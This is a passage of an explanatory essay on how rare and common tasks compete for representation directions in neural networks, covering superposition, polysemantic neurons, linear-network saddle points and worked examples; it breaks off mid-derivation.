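# Competition between rare and common tasks for shared directions in neural networks

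## What does it mean for tasks to compete inside a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples. Most networks learn many tasks from the same set of examples. A language model, for instance, learns French grammar, arithmetic and the names of chemical compounds from the same body of text. Some tasks appear in the examples far more often than others.

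All the tasks share the same weights and the same limited internal space, and rare tasks tend to be learned worst. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on mixtures of tasks. The small networks did badly on the rare tasks, even though they could have expressed each task in the mixture. Researchers describe this as competition between tasks, a figure of speech that covers two different things. The best weights for the whole mixture may leave no room for a rare task, or training steps that help with one task may undo earlier progress on another.

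### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. A layer with 1,000 neurons has a width of 1,000 and produces 1,000 numbers, so the representation is a vector in a 1,000-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Much of the vocabulary here comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who treat each feature as a direction in the space. If feature 1 has the value f₁ and direction w₁, feature 2 the value f₂ and direction w₂, and so on, then the representation is the sum

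h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The idea that each concept has its own direction is a working assumption with a good deal of evidence, but it has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites studies of language models in which a concept spans several dimensions or varies along a curve.

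We read a feature by taking the dot product of the representation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), an input with French at 3 and dog at 2 has the representation (3, 2). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 3, the correct value for French. The dog feature doesn't affect this result because the two directions are perpendicular (orthogonal), meaning their dot product is zero.

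### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions and no more. A third feature must overlap at least one of the others. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of w₁ and w₂ is −1/2 + 0 = −1/2, and the dot product of w₁ and w₃ is the same. For w₂ and w₃ it is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. So if only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, although the last two should be zero.

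This error is called interference, which happens when one feature disturbs the reading of another because their directions overlap. Rearranging the directions can't eliminate it. Shi and colleagues give a general lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, for d directions of length one in m dimensions. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5, and the arrangement above meets it exactly because each of its six ordered pairs contributes 1/4.

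Many networks apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. This can remove some of the error. For example, the readings 1, −1/2, −1/2 become 1, 0, 0, which is correct. Errors remain when features are active together. With features 1 and 2 both at value 1, each reads as 1/2. With all three at value 1, the vectors cancel, and the representation is the same as for an input with no features, so no method of reading can tell the two inputs apart.

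Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs appear together in only 0.01% of them, so most collisions that would cause errors are very rare. High-dimensional spaces also help, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

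### Why a muddled neuron proves little

A neuron corresponds to one coordinate of the representation, and the features need not line up with the coordinates. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Such neurons are very common. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. (A neuron can fail that test for other reasons too.)

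Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which searched language models for neurons that carry particular features, makes this point and adds that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition.

The simplest counterexample is a rotation. If the "French" and "dog" directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and the dot product of their directions is still zero, so each feature can be read back perfectly. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw this case next to one with overlapping directions, and the neurons are polysemantic in both.

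Two features can also come to share a neuron by chance. Training starts from random weights, and a neuron that happens to correlate with a feature at the start often ends up representing it. The same neuron may be the best early match for both dogs and airplanes. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report on a small model with a penalty that favours sparse activity, calculates that two features start on the same neuron with probability one over the number of neurons. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons there are 4,950 pairs, so about five pairs should start on the same neuron, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Some of these pairs still share a neuron at the end of training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper on the same effect, adds that noise in the neurons can cause features to share a neuron.

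In language, concepts can also be confused with words. A neuron active for both "lender" and "riverside" may simply be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) separated the effects of shared words and shared meanings in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters (weights). One word used with two meanings consistently produced more overlap than two words with the same meaning.

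Superposition may still cause much of the polysemanticity in real models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* supposes that it does, and doesn't demonstrate the alternatives in a real network. But a case for superposition requires evidence about the directions of the features and whether their values can be read back, which a list of polysemantic neurons doesn't provide.

### Training on a mixture

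The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves every weight a small distance against its slope, and training repeats this many thousands of times.

When the data mix several tasks, the loss is an average in which each task counts according to its frequency π, its share of the examples:

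L = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + π₃ℓ₃ + …

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on task 1 alone, and likewise for the other tasks. The gradient of the total loss is an average of the tasks' gradients, weighted in the same way. A task seen in 0.1% of examples has its gradient multiplied by 0.001. If one example of that task pushes the network's parameters as hard as one example of any other task, the task supplies a thousandth of the total push.

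In practice the push is also intermittent. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, and about 77% of batches of 256 contain no example of such a task, so the weights often go several updates in a row without any push from it.

A rare task's small contribution to the gradient can still be enough for the network to learn it, because the gradients of the common tasks shrink as the network learns those tasks. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the common tasks' gradients that depends on the residual, the part of those tasks' signal that the representation does not yet capture. Once the residual is close to zero, even a contribution scaled down to a thousandth may be the largest one left. The wide networks in their experiments learned tasks that made up as little as 0.25% of the examples.

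### Curvature

A slope of zero does not mean that training has found the best weights. Take a loss that depends on one weight:

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

The loss has a local maximum at w = 0, between two minima. The loss there is 1 and the slope is zero, so a training step from exactly that point leaves w unchanged. The loss is 0.98 at w = 0.1 and 0 at w = 1.

The second derivative, or curvature, is the rate at which the slope changes, and its sign distinguishes the hilltop from the valley. For this loss it is 12w² − 4, which gives −4 at w = 0 and 8 at w = 1. Where the slope is zero, a small move lowers the loss if the curvature is negative and raises it if the curvature is positive. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the curvature depends on which combination of them one changes, so the same point can be a valley along one change and a hilltop along another.

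### What can happen to a rare feature

Elhage and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which a network has one dimension to represent two features, one common and one rare. The network can store only the common feature, store only the rare one, or store both on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. If it stores both, it loses the ability to represent them together. So a rare feature may be absent from the representation, share a direction, or have a direction of its own. In one dimension, it can have its own direction only if the network drops the common feature, while a wider network may have a direction to spare.

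Scherlis and colleagues measure all three outcomes on one scale, capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension that a feature takes up. For directions of length one, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of its direction with every direction, including itself. An absent feature has capacity 0, a feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1, and each feature in the 120-degree arrangement has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, a limit the 120-degree arrangement reaches, since three times 2/3 is 2. Once the space is full, features compete in the exact sense that more capacity for one means less for another.

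The curvature of the loss also affects how capacity is divided among features. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to a feature's capacity is positive, each increase in capacity helps less than the one before, and it can be best to spread capacity over several features that share directions. If it is negative, each increase helps more, and every feature ends with capacity 0 or 1. In the toy models that Scherlis and colleagues examined, sparse inputs led to diminishing returns and so to sharing.

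That seems to favour rare features, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls natural candidates for superposition. Because a rare feature is seldom active, it seldom interferes with other features, but the network also gains little by storing it.

### Room in the representation and conflict in training

Features compete for directions even when a network has the best possible weights for its width. Unlimited data and a perfect training method would not remove this competition, because there would still be more features than directions. In the linear networks that Huang and colleagues analyse, the directions go to the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its frequency multiplied by how much representing it reduces the loss.

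Whether two tasks' gradients conflict depends on the network's weights at that moment in training. Suppose a network has two weights, and at their current values the common task's gradient is (3, −1) and the rare task's is (0, 1). A small step against the common task's gradient changes the weights by (−0.03, 0.01), which lowers the common task's loss and raises the rare task's loss by about 0.01. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, and when it is negative, a small step that lowers one task's loss along its gradient raises the other's. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, here about −0.32, and call the effect gradient interference. It is easy to confuse with interference between feature directions, which is an error in reading a finished representation.

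Either kind of competition can occur without the other. A wide network may have room for both tasks, yet early updates for one can still work against the other. A rare feature can also be left without a direction even though the gradients do not conflict. Suppose that in one of the linear networks of Huang and colleagues, the best features of the common tasks occupy every direction, and a rare feature is perpendicular to all of them. The gradient of the common tasks is zero because they already have their best arrangement. The gradient of the rare task is also zero because the representation contains no trace of its feature, so a small change in the weights does not affect its loss to first order. As at w = 0 in the one-variable example, the slope gives no information, and the curvature determines whether tilting an occupied direction slightly towards the rare feature would raise or lower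 the total loss.

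## When does a rare task take a direction from a common one?

In a linear network, a rare task's feature can take a direction from a common task if the rare feature has the higher utility. The easiest direction to take is the one with the lowest utility among those the common tasks occupy. Huang and colleagues prove this for a model simple enough to solve by hand. The same calculation gives the width at which a rare feature first gets a direction.

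### The linear model

The input x is a list of D independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. D is 1,024 in the experiments. A shared encoder turns x into a representation of width N, smaller than D, in which each number is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Each task has its own decoder, which computes its output as weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. The network has no ReLU or other nonlinear step. Every example comes with a task number, which selects the decoder.

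The correct outputs are weighted sums of the inputs too. A task has one or more features, and each feature is a direction b of length one in the input space. The feature's value on an input x is the dot product b·x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The target has one entry per feature, equal to √λ times the feature's value. A decoder that always outputs 0 for this entry has a mean squared error of λ, and one that recovers the feature perfectly has an error of 0, so λ is the loss the network removes by representing the feature perfectly. A task's values of λ, listed from largest to smallest, form its spectrum.

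Huang and colleagues make all the features perpendicular to one another, both within and between tasks, by giving each task its own block of the input's entries.

In this model, a task is rare if few examples have targets that depend on its features. All features, including those of rare tasks, are nonzero in practically every input. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, a rare feature is one that is seldom active.

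### Which features does the best encoder keep?

An encoder of width N preserves the part of x that lies in an N-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. For a feature with direction b, let p be the squared length of b's projection onto that subspace. Then p is 1 if the subspace contains b and 0 if b is perpendicular to it.

For values in between, split b into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The representation determines the inside part's contribution to b·x exactly. It carries no information about the outside part's contribution, which has variance 1 − p, because perpendicular components of x are independent. The best possible decoder therefore has an error of λ(1 − p) on this feature. Weighting each task by its frequency π gives the total loss

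L = Σ πλ(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all features of all tasks. The factor πλ is the feature's utility. The loss is the total utility of all the features minus the utility that the encoder captures, Σ πλp.

Each p is at most 1, and the p values sum to at most N, because the features are perpendicular and the subspace has N dimensions. Each feature lowers the loss by its p times its utility. The best encoder therefore has p = 1 for the N features with the highest utility and p = 0 for the rest, since shifting any amount of p to a feature with lower utility would raise the loss.

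Huang and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 3 by collecting all the tasks into one matrix, M, whose eigenvectors are the features and whose eigenvalues are the utilities. The best N-dimensional subspace is then the one spanned by the N eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, by a result Ky Fan published in 1949.

By the theorem, a feature's critical width is one more than the number of features with higher utility. The theorem also implies that each task's final loss is the sum of λ over its features that the encoder leaves out. A task can therefore be partly learned, with its strongest features represented and the others missing.

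Replacing the N neurons with N independent mixtures of them leaves the loss unchanged, because the decoders can undo the mixing. The loss therefore does not determine what any single neuron does, and a rare feature that takes a direction in the representation may be spread over all the neurons.

### Tilting an occupied direction

Theorem 3 describes the best encoder, but training changes the weights in small steps from their current values and may not reach it. If a network's N directions hold the N most useful common features and no trace of the rare one, can a small change to the weights introduce the rare feature?

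Pick one of the occupied directions, u, with utility μ, and call the rare feature's direction b, with utility πλ. Now rotate the occupied direction towards the rare one by an angle θ:

v(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · b

At θ = 0 the direction is still u, and at 90 degrees b has replaced it. The other N − 1 directions stay where they are. The projection of u onto v has squared length cos²θ, and the projection of b has squared length sin²θ, so this one direction captures a utility of

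μ cos²θ + πλ sin²θ.

Before the rotation it captured μ. Since cos²θ = 1 − sin²θ, the captured utility changes by (πλ − μ) sin²θ, and the loss changes by the opposite amount:

ΔL = (μ − πλ) sin²θ

That is the proof of Proposition 6 in Huang and colleagues. The slope of the loss curve at tilt θ is (μ − πλ) sin 2θ, which is zero at θ = 0 whatever the utilities. A small tilt therefore lowers the loss only if the curvature there, 2(μ − πλ), is negative, which requires the rare feature's utility, πλ, to exceed μ, the utility of the feature already using the direction. The curvature is lowest for the occupied direction with the smallest μ, so the rare feature enters most easily there. If it cannot enter there, it cannot enter through any other direction.

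When the rare feature has the higher utility, the loss keeps falling as the direction rotates from the common feature (0 degrees) to the rare one (90 degrees). At 45 degrees, the direction captures half of each feature's variance, and the loss is exactly halfway between its values at the two ends. Unless the utilities are equal, one end has a lower loss than any angle in between, so the best encoder in this model gives a rare feature either a whole direction or none.

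### Why the slope is zero

The slope at the common-only network is zero because the encoder and the decoder depend on each other, which is easier to see if they have separate weights. Let e be the amount of the rare feature that the encoder mixes into an occupied direction, and let d be the weight with which the rare task's decoder reads that direction. In the common-only network both are zero. For small values, the total loss changes by approximately

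μe² + πd² − 2π√λ · de.

The term μe² is the error that the rare feature causes in the common task's output, and πd² is the error that the common feature causes in the rare task's output. Only the last term lowers the loss, and it is zero unless both weights have moved. Changing either weight alone therefore raises the loss, and the average gradient does not start moving either one.

Changing e and d together can help. For a given e, the best decoder weight is d = √λ · e. Substituting it leaves (μ − πλ)e², which gives the same entry test as before.

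A rare feature therefore needs a perturbation to enter, and ordinary training supplies several. The initial weights are random, and a random subspace of width N captures an average share N/D of any feature, so the encoder starts with a trace of every rare feature. Random batches also help, because in a finite batch the rare feature correlates slightly with the occupied directions by chance. This correlation gives the decoder a small nonzero weight, which lets the gradient reach the encoder.

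After that, the curvature determines how fast the rare feature enters. If the angle θ were the only weight, each training step with step size η would multiply a small θ by about 1 + 2η(πλ − μ), so a rare feature with a utility only slightly above μ would enter very slowly. This factor is an average over the whole mixture and ignores the order of the examples. The order matters when updates for common tasks return a small θ to zero before the next rare example arrives.

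### A worked example

Suppose a mixture has two tasks. The common task makes up 90% of the examples and has five features, with λ equal to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Their utilities are 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and 0.05625. The rare task makes up 10% of the examples and has one feature with λ = 1, so its utility is 0.1.

The critical width of the rare feature is 5. In a network of width 4 that has learned only the common task, the weakest occupied direction has utility 0.1125, so the curvature towards the rare feature is 2(0.1125 − 0.1) = +0.025 and the rare feature stays out. A tilt of 10 degrees raises the loss by about 0.0004. At width 5, the weakest occupied direction has utility 0.05625, so the curvature is 2(0.05625 − 0.1) = −0.0875 and the rare feature enters. The same tilt then lowers the loss by about 0.0013.

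Raising the rare task's frequency can have the same effect as adding a fifth neuron. If the rare task's frequency is π, the common task's is 1 − π, and the fourth common feature has utility (1 − π)/8. The rare feature has the higher utility when π > (1 − π)/8, or π > 1/9 (about 11.1%). So at width 4, raising the rare task's frequency from 10% to slightly more than 11.1% is enough. The table gives the threshold for each width.

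| Width | Utility of the weakest occupied direction | Curvature towards the rare feature | Rare-task frequency needed for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.6 | above 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | +0.7 | above 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.225 | +0.25 | above 20% |
| 4 | 0.1125 | +0.025 | above 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.05625 | −0.0875 | above 5.9% |

(The second and third columns assume that the rare task has a frequency of 10%.)

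Based on this trade-off, Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a network more examples of a target task may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the network larger. In the example, that holds at width 4, where the rare feature narrowly misses getting a direction. At width 1, the rare task would have to make up more than half of the data.

### What the common task loses

Huang and colleagues' proof of Proposition 6 is about the total loss, which at a fixed width can fall while a common task gets worse. Their main text describes the proposition as if the rare feature could enter without harming the common tasks, but the proof doesn't show this.

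The network of width 5 is an example. Before it represents the rare feature, the common task has a loss of 0 and the rare task a loss of 1, so the total is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Afterwards, the rare task's loss is 0, but the network no longer represents the common task's fifth feature, which raises that task's loss to 1/16. The total still falls, to 0.9 × 1/16 = 0.05625.

A weak gradient from the common task also does not guarantee that the rare task can take a direction without resistance. In the common-only network of width 5, the common task's residual and gradient are both zero. As soon as the fifth direction tilts, the common task's gradient points back towards the old position. The rare task still takes the direction because its pull is proportional to 0.1, while the common task's is proportional to 0.05625.

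When the width is at least 6, the five common features leave at least one direction idle. An idle direction has zero utility, so the curvature towards the rare feature is 2(0 − 0.1) = −0.2, and the rare feature can enter without displacing anything. The main text's description fits networks with a spare direction, while the entry test also covers networks without one.

### An older result on principal components

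Most of this mathematics is older than the question about rare tasks. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied linear networks with a single hidden layer narrower than the input. They asked whether training could get stuck in a local minimum, a point better than all its neighbours but not the best overall.

Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A linear network with p hidden neurons that must reproduce its input does best by keeping the first p of these directions. Baldi and Hornik proved that this solution is the only minimum, apart from equivalent choices of weights. The loss also has zero slope when the network keeps another set of p principal directions, but those solutions are saddle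 points, where the loss rises along some changes of the weights and falls along others.

The theorem also covers targets other than the input, so it applies to a mixture of tasks. Multiplying each task's targets and decoder weights by √π and stacking all the decoders into one gives a single linear network with the same loss. The eigenvalues in the theorem become the utilities πλ. A network that represents only common features is then at the minimum if the rare feature's utility is too low for it to displace one of them, and at a saddle point if the utility is high enough.

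The proof is also the same. Baldi and Hornik take an occupied direction u and a missing direction b with a larger eigenvalue, and replace u with (u + εb)/√(1 + ε²) for a small ε. The error falls by the difference between the eigenvalues times ε²/(1 + ε²). Setting ε = tan θ turns this factor into sin²θ and gives the formula in Proposition 6. Huang and colleagues add the interpretation of the eigenvalues as frequency times λ, and use it to predict which tasks a network of a given width will learn.

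The worked example has six features. For a network of width 5 with all its directions in use, the loss has zero slope at six arrangements, each of which leaves out one feature. At each arrangement, the loss falls if any direction occupied by a feature with lower utility than the missing one turns toward the missing feature.

| Missing feature | Total loss | Occupied directions through which it can enter |
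|---|---|---|
| Common, λ = 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Common, λ = 1/2 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Common, λ = 1/4 | 0.225 | 3 |
| Common, λ = 1/8 | 0.1125 | 2 |
| Rare, λ = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Common, λ = 1/16 | 0.05625 | 0 (the minimum) |

Baldi describes this general pattern in *Linear Learning*: the lower the error at a saddle point, the fewer the directions of escape, and the harder it is to leave. This makes rare features harder to learn. A network that has learned everything except a rare feature of modest utility is at one of the lowest saddle points, and in the example only one of its five occupied directions allows escape.

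Idle slots in a network add further directions in which the loss can fall from a point of zero slope. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) counts the descending directions at such points in networks that reproduce their input. With ℓ of k slots in use and m principal directions in the data, the idle slots add (k − ℓ)(m − ℓ) descending directions, one for each pairing of an idle slot with a missing principal direction. By the same count, a network of width 6 that holds only the five common features gains one descending direction.

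Baldi and Hornik accepted that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle point, but they considered it unlikely in practice. Networks usually learn from one example or a few at a time, so the direction of each step differs from the true gradient. These differences are the kind of perturbation needed for training to leave a saddle point and learn a rare feature.

The argument is weaker for networks with more layers. Baldi argued that deep linear networks also have no local minima other than global ones, because several linear layers can be collapsed into two. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved in full that every local minimum of a deep linear network is global and that every other point of zero slope is a saddle point. But he also showed that some saddle points of deeper networks have no direction of negative curvature. The loss can still fall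 from such a point, but the second derivative isn't enough to find the way down. This can't happen in a network with a single hidden layer, such as the model of Huang and colleagues, so the sign of the curvature is enough to tell saddle points from minima there.

The layers must also be fully connected. Baldi conjectured that local minima may appear when a network with several layers lacks some connections. If he is right, such a network could fail to learn a rare feature even though the feature's utility is high enough.

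### Tests with 32 tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training linear networks on mixtures of up to 32 tasks. They trained the encoder and decoders together, usually for 100,000 steps, with new random examples at every step. They did not insert the theory's ideal decoders or force the encoder's directions to stay perpendicular, so the experiments test whether ordinary training produces the encoder that the theorem describes.

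The frequency of task k was proportional to 1/k^β, so a larger β makes the mixture more uneven. Most runs used β = 2. With that value and 32 tasks, the most frequent task makes up about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%.

For every task, the utilities predict the widths at which its first, second and third features should enter. These critical widths form staircases when plotted against the task's rank. Huang and colleagues compared them with trained networks for four values of β between 0.5 and 2 and for widths from 8 to 128. In all four mixtures, each network had learned the tasks whose first feature was predicted to enter by that network's width. When the mixture was more uneven, the networks used more of their width for additional features of the most frequent tasks and less for rarer tasks.

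This effect can be large. Suppose a mixture has 32 tasks, the features of every task have λ equal to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the task frequencies fall in the same proportions. Then the utility of feature j of task k is proportional to 1/(kj)². The first feature of task 32 ranks behind the 113 features for which kj is less than 32, so a network would need a width of at least 114 to learn anything about that task.

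In a sharper test, every task has a single feature with λ = 1. The utilities then have the same order as the frequencies, so task k should first be learned at exactly width k. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 17 widths between 1 and 64 and counted a task as learned once the encoder captured more than half of its feature. The results matched the prediction almost perfectly, with small deviations because some widths were skipped. For example, they trained no network of width 5, so task 5 could not appear until width 6.

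These results don't show whether the narrow networks had failed to learn the rare tasks or were learning them slowly, so Huang and colleagues extended the training to 1 million steps for six widths between 8 and 256. The loss on tasks that fitted into a network was near zero by step 100,000 and stayed there. The loss on the other tasks remained near what a network gets by always outputting the mean, and the curves did not begin to bend downwards. Positive curvature predicts this result. If these networks had been leaving a saddle point slowly, ten times as much training should have revealed some progress.

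The experiments described so far cannot separate frequency from utility, because all the tasks in a mixture had the same spectrum. In further runs, Huang and colleagues varied the spectra so that tasks differed in complexity, defined as the number of features needed to account for 90% of a task's signal. Every task in the main experiments had a complexity of 5. In the further runs, complexity ranged from 4 to 7 in one set of mixtures and from 2 to 12 in another, and the most frequent task was the simplest and the rarest the most complex.

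With the wider range, frequency no longer predicted the order of learning. The third feature of the rarest task was learned before some later features of more frequent tasks. This happened because a simple task has a steep spectrum, so its later features remove very little loss and have low utility, even if the task is common. For example, a third feature with λ = 0.01 has a utility of 0.002 in a task with a frequency of 20%, while one with λ = 0.3 has a utility of 0.006 in a task with a frequency of only 2%. The losses of the trained networks still matched those calculated by assuming that N neurons learn the N features with the highest utility.

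The agreement is close, but the data in these tests satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction. The tests show that ordinary training finds the best linear encoder, which a proof about optimal weights could not establish by itself. The language-model experiments in the same paper are more relevant to whether utility plays the same role in networks that break the assumptions.

### What the model assumes

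Because the tasks are orthogonal, a feature's utility, the amount of loss it removes, does not depend on which other features the network represents. One can therefore rank all the features in a single list. If a rare feature overlapped with the common ones, a network would capture part of it while learning the common tasks. The slope at the start would then generally be nonzero, and the best directions would be mixtures of features from different tasks.

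Unlike most networks, this one also receives the task number with every example. A language model has to identify the task, such as arithmetic or French grammar, from the text, and this may itself require directions in the representation. The critical widths in the linear model count only the directions needed for the answers. Separate decoders also help because the weights that produce one task's output never have to serve another task.

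The network is linear and all the features are always active, so a shared direction is never the best choice. When a common and a rare feature share a direction, they interfere on every input, and a linear decoder cannot remove the error.

The outcome would be different if the common feature were zero in every example of the rare task and the rare feature were zero in every example of the common task. A single neuron could then carry the sum of the two features. Because one of them would always be zero, the sum would equal the current task's target value, and the decoder selected by the task number could read it without error. Both tasks would have zero loss at width 1, where Theorem 3 allows only one of the two features to have a direction.

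## What changes when features can share a direction?

With a ReLU on the output, a common and a rare feature can share one neuron even if the decoder receives no task number identifying the active feature. One feature can make the neuron's value positive and the other can make it negative, and each output can discard values with the wrong sign. Errors then occur only when both features are active.

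### The toy model

Several earlier papers had suggested that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely and showed that it does.

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Write p = 1 − S for the feature's frequency, which here means the share of inputs in which it is active. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a representation with m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

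x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature through the dot product with its own direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each output. A linear version of the network leaves out the ReLU. The loss is the average over all inputs of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. The average of x² for a value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so a network that always outputs 0 for a feature loses pI/3 on it. That is the feature's utility in this model.

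A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance stored more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero in 80% of inputs, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

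Larger networks behaved similarly. With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear version always kept the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when features were always active, but stored more features as they became sparser. The less important features began to share directions first, while the most important ones kept their own.

### Why a linear network gains nothing

For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks and arrive at a loss of roughly this form:

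L ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum, the feature benefit, falls to zero as each feature's direction approaches length one. The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features and measures interference.

With two features and one dimension, each feature has a single number as its weight. Storing only the common feature, with weights (1, 0), gives a loss of I₂. Storing both, with weights (1, −1), removes the benefit loss but adds interference of I₁ + I₂, which is more than the loss from dropping either feature. The weights (1, 1) give the same loss, because squaring the dot product removes its sign.

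Partial sharing doesn't help either. The loss is between the loss from dropping the rare feature and the loss from dropping the common one, as with a tilted direction in the linear model.

The result depends on training the network to reconstruct the whole input. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and changed the loss to count only the error on one target feature per example. They trained the network to represent 100 features in two dimensions. In a run where almost every example also contained weak non-target features, the network gave every feature some direction. When each feature was input alone, its own output was the largest for 31 of the 100. With sparser inputs, that number easily passed 50.

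Readers of the post objected that a loss like this makes the task unrealistically easy, since it doesn't penalize false readings on inactive features. Roe and Goldstein accept that selecting one output acts as a hidden nonlinearity, and they describe the work as about 30 hours of quick experiments. The experiments show that the penalty for false readings keeps a linear network from sharing directions. The ReLU removes part of that penalty in a different way.

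### What the ReLU changes

When features are sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain only one feature. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, about 77% of inputs are empty, 20% have exactly one active feature and 2% have more. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the loss by the number of active features and look at the part with one. If the active feature has the value 1, that part is

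L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

This loss has the same two sums as the linear loss, but a negative dot product now adds nothing to the interference unless the bias is large enough to make the total positive. With weights (1, −1) and no bias, both sums are zero.

For example, a common feature with value 0.8 sets the neuron to 0.8, so the common output is 0.8 and the rare output is ReLU(−0.8) = 0. A rare feature with value 0.5 sets the neuron to −0.5, so the common output is 0 and the rare output is 0.5. In both cases the network rebuilds the input exactly. If the two features occur together with these values, the neuron is 0.3, the common output is 0.3 and the rare output is 0. Each output is then wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two values.

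A network can also handle a small positive overlap. If two directions have a dot product of 0.2, a bias of −0.2 removes the false reading that each feature produces along the other's direction. The bias also lowers the correct readings, so the network has to lengthen its weight vectors to compensate. Elhage and colleagues found such negative biases in networks trained on very sparse features.

This works only if the ReLU is in the decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate that, when both features are either on or off and equally frequent, the best linear decoder for the same neuron explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

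### The phase diagram

To find out when two features will share a direction, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both together from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

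The networks dropped the second feature, stored both features in opposite directions, or dropped the first feature. Each outcome filled its own region of the diagram, with sharp borders between regions. Elhage and colleagues also wrote a formula for the loss at each of the three weight settings, (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and checked which loss was lowest. The calculated diagram had the same regions. At a border, the lowest loss switches from one formula to another, a pattern physicists call a first-order phase change.

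They repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, where features can share a direction in more than one way. The extra feature can share a direction with one of the others, or the other two can share a direction and leave the extra feature a dimension of its own.

### When one feature is rarer than the other

In those diagrams, all features have the same frequency. The following extension to unequal frequencies is not in the paper. Let the common feature have frequency p₁ and importance I₁, and let the rare feature have frequency p₂ and importance I₂. The features are independent, there is no bias, and each weight is 1, 0 or −1.

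If the network ignores the rare feature, it loses I₂x₂² whenever that feature is active, or I₂p₂/3 on average.

If it stores the features in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability p₁p₂. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random values between 0 and 1 exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its average square is

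∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 2/4 = 1/6.

The total loss is therefore p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. Sharing beats ignoring the rare feature when

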